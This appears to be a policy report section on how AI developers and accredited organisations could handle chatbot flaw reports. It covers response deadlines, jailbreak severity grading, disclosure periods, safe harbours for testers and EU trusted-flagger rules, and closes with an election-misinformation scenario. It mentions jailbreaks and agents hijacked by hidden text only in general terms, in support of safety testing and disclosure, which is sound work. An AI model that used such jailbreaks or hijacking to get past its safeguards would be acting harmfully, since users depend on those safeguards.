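A group that monitors a chatbot in Romanian or Yoruba could gain official status and still wait months for an answer, since even the DSA sets no fixed deadline for platforms to respond. A priority channel for flaw reports would need to place firmer duties on the developer and, in return, some duties on the organisations using it.

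### What the developer would owe

The simplest duty is to acknowledge a report immediately, with a reference number and the time it arrived, so that there is a record of when the response period began. At the workshop that Sekwenz and colleagues held, trusted flaggers debated whether to count from submission or from the platform's acknowledgement, and some acknowledgements never came. If a company acknowledges a Monday report on Thursday and decides on Friday, four days have passed since submission but only one since acknowledgement. Counting from submission means that a company gains no extra time by acknowledging late.

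Deadlines could depend on severity, as they do in California's SB 53. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but requires them to alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A flaw channel might similarly allow one day for a danger to life and 30 days for a suspected bias that takes thousands of tests to confirm.

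Someone has to decide how severe a flaw is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, by private and inconsistent criteria, so one developer may dismiss a flaw that another treats as an emergency. They propose that developers publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count such cases in its published statistics. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale, but it covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

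A severity scale should also account for timing. A wrong polling date does little damage a year before an election, but the same error in the final week could keep people from voting.

The decision and the remedy need separate deadlines. If only the decision has one, a company can meet it by refusing quickly. But Cattell and colleagues point out that repairing a model can mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, so a fixed date for a complete repair may be unrealistic. A developer that needs months for this can often make a temporary fix within a day, such as having the chatbot link to an official source instead of answering.

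The developer would also have to give reasons for its decision. e-Enfance wants platforms to justify their decisions even when they take no action. When answering a flaw report, the developer should state which standard it applied and, if it could not reproduce the fault, which version it tested and how many runs it did.

Finally, the developer would record what it changed, when, and how the model performed afterwards. Otherwise it could close a report by redefining the model's purpose. For example, it might respond to a report of wrong polling dates by adding a line to its terms telling people not to rely on the chatbot for election information, while the chatbot kept giving the same wrong dates.

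### What the organisation would owe

The evidence an organisation must supply should also depend on the severity of the alleged harm. One genuine transcript of a chatbot encouraging suicide should be enough to trigger the deadline, whereas a claim of bias would need test results first.

Some reports are dangerous in themselves, because proof that a model gives weapons instructions may contain the instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that confidentiality terms should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their findings generally once the problem is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers.

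Organisations would have to disclose their funding too. In its draft guidelines, the Commission asks trusted flaggers to report how they stay independent of platforms. The Global Network Initiative wants them to also explain how they stay independent of law enforcement and other parts of the state.

An organisation that repeatedly files bad reports should lose its status, but a developer's failure to reproduce a fault is a poor test of whether a report is bad. If ten accurate reports each described a fault that appears in 2% of conversations, a developer that tested for each fault in only ten conversations would probably miss about eight of them. It would be fairer to count a report as bad only if the organisation had altered the evidence, selected it misleadingly or failed to keep it.

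There is also disagreement about who should build the case against a careless organisation. According to eco, the draft guidelines would make a platform carry out a detailed assessment before reporting a trusted flagger to the regulator. eco thinks the platform should only have to submit substantial evidence and leave the assessment to the regulator. eco's approach would spare platforms work and leave the judgement to a more neutral body, but it would also make it easier for a platform to have a troublesome flagger suspended.

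An organisation can also lose its competence without sending a bad report, which is one reason the Global Network Initiative proposes ending indefinite status. Its submission isn't entirely clear about who should have to renew, because the final recommendations cover flaggers in general but the detailed argument covers only those affiliated with governments. One suggested test is the share of an organisation's notices that meet the draft's standards for precision and supporting evidence.

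Ireland's three-year terms already apply to a Jewish community body, a music rights organisation and an internet hotline, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*. If renewal took the 200 hours that one trusted flagger spent on its first application, the work would average 100 hours a year for a two-year term and about 67 for a three-year term. A regulator could reduce this work by looking mainly at the flagger's recent reports. Recent reports would also be better evidence for AI, because skill at testing one year's chatbots may not carry over to the next.

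### Publication after a fixed period

In software security, coordinated disclosure works without needing a regulator to step in, because the finder sets a date and may publish then even if the vendor has done nothing. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, confirmed in July 2025 that it gives vendors 90 days to fix a weakness. If the vendor does so in time, the team waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users can install the update.

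AI companies follow similar customs when they find weaknesses in other people's software. Anthropic aims to follow the industry's disclosure norms, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to responsible disclosure.

Both companies impose stricter terms in the programmes that reward outsiders for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements with no end date. Anthropic's terms barred them from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Secrecy about weapons is sensible, but a ban that continues after the jailbreak is fixed mainly protects the company's reputation.

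A fixed period before publication suits a fault that attackers could exploit and that the developer can repair with a specific change, such as an AI agent's vulnerability to hidden text that hijacks it. Secrecy protects users until the repair, and the publication date puts pressure on the developer to make it.

For some jailbreaks, 90 days may be too short. If a jailbreak still produced instructions for a chemical weapon on day 90, publishing it could help someone build one. The same jailbreak might also work on other companies' models, including downloaded copies that the developer can no longer update. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because repairs take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both could be right about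 different jailbreaks, so a single deadline for all of them would be hard to justify.

One solution is to let an independent body set the date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, keep the details secret for a limited period, and later publish how long each repair took. The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel propose would also handle developers' requests for more time.

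For other faults, 90 days is far too long. If an AI system gives the wrong polling date, disclosing the error doesn't help attackers, and publishing the correct date helps voters even before the developer acts. Disclosing bias in a hiring system gives attackers little help either, although the developer might fairly get a few days to check the figures.

Publication puts little pressure on a developer if the public isn't interested in the fault. In those cases a regulator would need the power to impose fines. Fining a developer for each missed deadline could encourage hasty refusals, so it might be better to fine developers that answer too few reports on time over, say, six months.

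### Legal protection for testers

An organisation can break a developer's terms by gathering evidence. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service may prohibit "automatic data collection", which could cover a program that asks a chatbot the same question 200 times. Deliberately seeking harmful answers often breaches usage policies too, so a helpline that tests how a chatbot responds to suicidal users might lose its account.

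A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for many companies, offers standard wording for AI in its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms and promises not to sue testers or report them to the authorities, even if they bypass technical protections. If someone else sues a tester, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith. Testers must try to avoid harming anyone and must use what they learn mainly to improve safety. They may lose the safe harbour if they withhold findings until the company pays.

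The promise covers only the company's own systems, and only research that testers report to the company while the programme is running. If a charity tests a bank's chatbot that runs on another company's model, the bank's promise does not bind the model's developer. The wording also does not clearly protect a group that publishes its findings without reporting them to the company.

Adoption is voluntary, and companies that accept the terms can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. OpenAI, for instance, selects a network of outside testers and commissions their work.

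In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for such research. Some have since become slightly more open. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish security weaknesses if they coordinate the timing with the company. Anthropic has also opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use this channel without a non-disclosure agreement and can also tell other affected developers.

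Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, as of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks and problems with model content from any vulnerability programmes they had. None of these arrangements clearly protects a charity that tests how a chatbot responds to a teenager in crisis.

A safe harbour also offers less protection if the company alone judges who acted in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that Meta and Anthropic had reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgment. Public accreditation could help, for example if a law required developers to presume that an accredited organisation was acting in good faith unless they had evidence otherwise.

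### The dispute over technical duties in the EU

An organisation with evidence needs a workable way to submit it. Chapter 5 of the Commission's draft guidelines covers this for trusted flaggers, and industry and flaggers want different things from it.

The draft recommends dedicated channels for trusted flaggers, extra steps to verify who is sending a notice, and an API through which a flagger's software could submit notices and retrieve the results. BVDW and eco object that Article 22 requires none of this. BVDW wants the Commission to prescribe prompt and careful decisions on priority notices and let each platform choose its methods.

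The DSA gives them some support. Article 22 refers to notices that flaggers submit through the ordinary mechanism in Article 16, so it does not plainly require a separate one. BVDW adds that the Commission's power to issue guidelines covers accreditation, suspension and revocation, but not platforms' technical arrangements. However, Article 22 requires platforms to take the "necessary technical and organisational measures" to give trusted flaggers' notices priority, which a platform can't do unless it can distinguish those notices from others.

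e-Enfance wants a separate portal on every platform that recognises the sender, tracks each notice and allows follow-up, with a backup in case it fails. It also wants a common European form for content involving minors, with the same fields and evidence requirements everywhere. Platforms currently ask for different combinations of links, screenshots and account names, and sometimes one platform's own forms differ. Consumer groups told heise online that fraudsters generate advertisements automatically while flaggers have to report them by hand.

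Industry's argument is strongest for small platforms, many of which have received few notices or none, so building an API for them would be a waste. The argument is weaker for large platforms such as TikTok, which received 1,021 notices from e-Enfance in 2025. An API that saved five minutes on each notice would have saved the helpline about 85 hours.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because even a rule about results would have to prescribe some methods. Regulators cannot enforce a result without measuring it. The draft expects platforms to process trusted flaggers' notices faster, on average, than other notices about the same type of content. BVDW would prefer the median, since a few complex cases can distort an average. A regulator would also need a figure that reflects slow cases, such as the time within which the platform decided 90% of notices. All of these figures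 require reliable timestamps and a way to identify each notice.

An AI developer might be able to use one portal for both accredited and partner organisations. eco welcomes a provision in the draft that lets platforms do this as long as trusted flaggers keep their priority. EFF wants accreditation to supplement company partnerships rather than replace them, especially for groups outside the EU that cannot become trusted flaggers.

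### Nine days before an election

Suppose that on a Friday, nine days before a Sunday election in Romania, a voters' group finds that a chatbot is giving people the wrong polling date. The chatbot gives a wrong date in 40 of 200 fresh conversations in Romanian and in none of 200 in English. If 10,000 people a day ask in Romanian, about 2,000 a day get a wrong date, or 18,000 over nine days. The group could report this through four kinds of channel.

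| Channel | Who may report | Who must answer | By when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open form | Anyone | Probably nobody, as a wrong date may not be illegal content | No deadline | The group can publish |
| Company's partner channel | Organisations the company has chosen | The company, if its own terms promise an answer | The company's own target, if it has one | The group can contact staff it knows, or publish if its terms allow |
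| State-accredited channel (hypothetical) | Organisations accredited for election information | The developer, by law | 24 hours for a decision and a temporary fix | The group can publish, and the regulator can order an answer and impose a fine |
| Complaint to a regulator under the DSA | Users, or organisations acting for them | The regulator must assess the complaint | No deadline | The group can press the regulator or publish |

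*Open form.* The group first has to find the right form. OpenAI's policy on cataloguing security vulnerabilities excludes "model hallucinations", or false statements made up by a model, and directs people to other channels. The company's Safety Bug Bounty may accept other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. Wrong polling dates might qualify, but the group could not count on it. If the developer took seven days to send a first reply, as OpenAI did with CCDH, about 14,000 people would have received a wrong date by then.

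With a partner channel, a group that isn't a partner has to persuade one to forward its report. If the developer matched Meta's 2024 record with its partners, it would probably answer within a day, but about one report in five would take more than five days. In this example, a delay that long would mean over 10,000 wrong answers. The group should check before any emergency whether the channel's confidentiality terms would allow it to warn voters.

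*State-accredited channel.* No current law provides such a channel for ordinary chatbot answers. A 24-hour deadline would be reasonable because the developer can check the date on the electoral authority's website within minutes, then make the chatbot link to that page. If the law instead allowed one working day and the group reported on Friday afternoon, the developer would have until Monday afternoon, and the chatbot would give about 4,000 more wrong answers in the two extra days.

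The channel would also be useless if no organisation had accreditation for election information in Romania. If the developer ignored the deadline, any fine would almost certainly come after the vote, so the immediate sanction would be publicity.

The group could complain to Romania's regulator, ANCOM, on behalf of a user. If the chatbot were ChatGPT, ANCOM could forward the complaint to the Irish regulator. The complaint would have to allege a breach of the DSA, and OpenAI's duty to assess risks to elections starts only in January 2027. Even a fast regulator would be unlikely to finish in nine days. The complaint could still help with the next election if it led the regulator to ask how the developer tests election answers in Romanian.

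On the same Friday, the group could report the fault to the developer, alert the electoral authority and publish the correct date, unless it had agreed to keep its findings confidential. When the developer announced a fix, the group could repeat its 200 conversations. If it found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1.5%. The group should also ask in Hungarian, which about a million people in Romania speak, because a fix for Romanian might not work in other languages.
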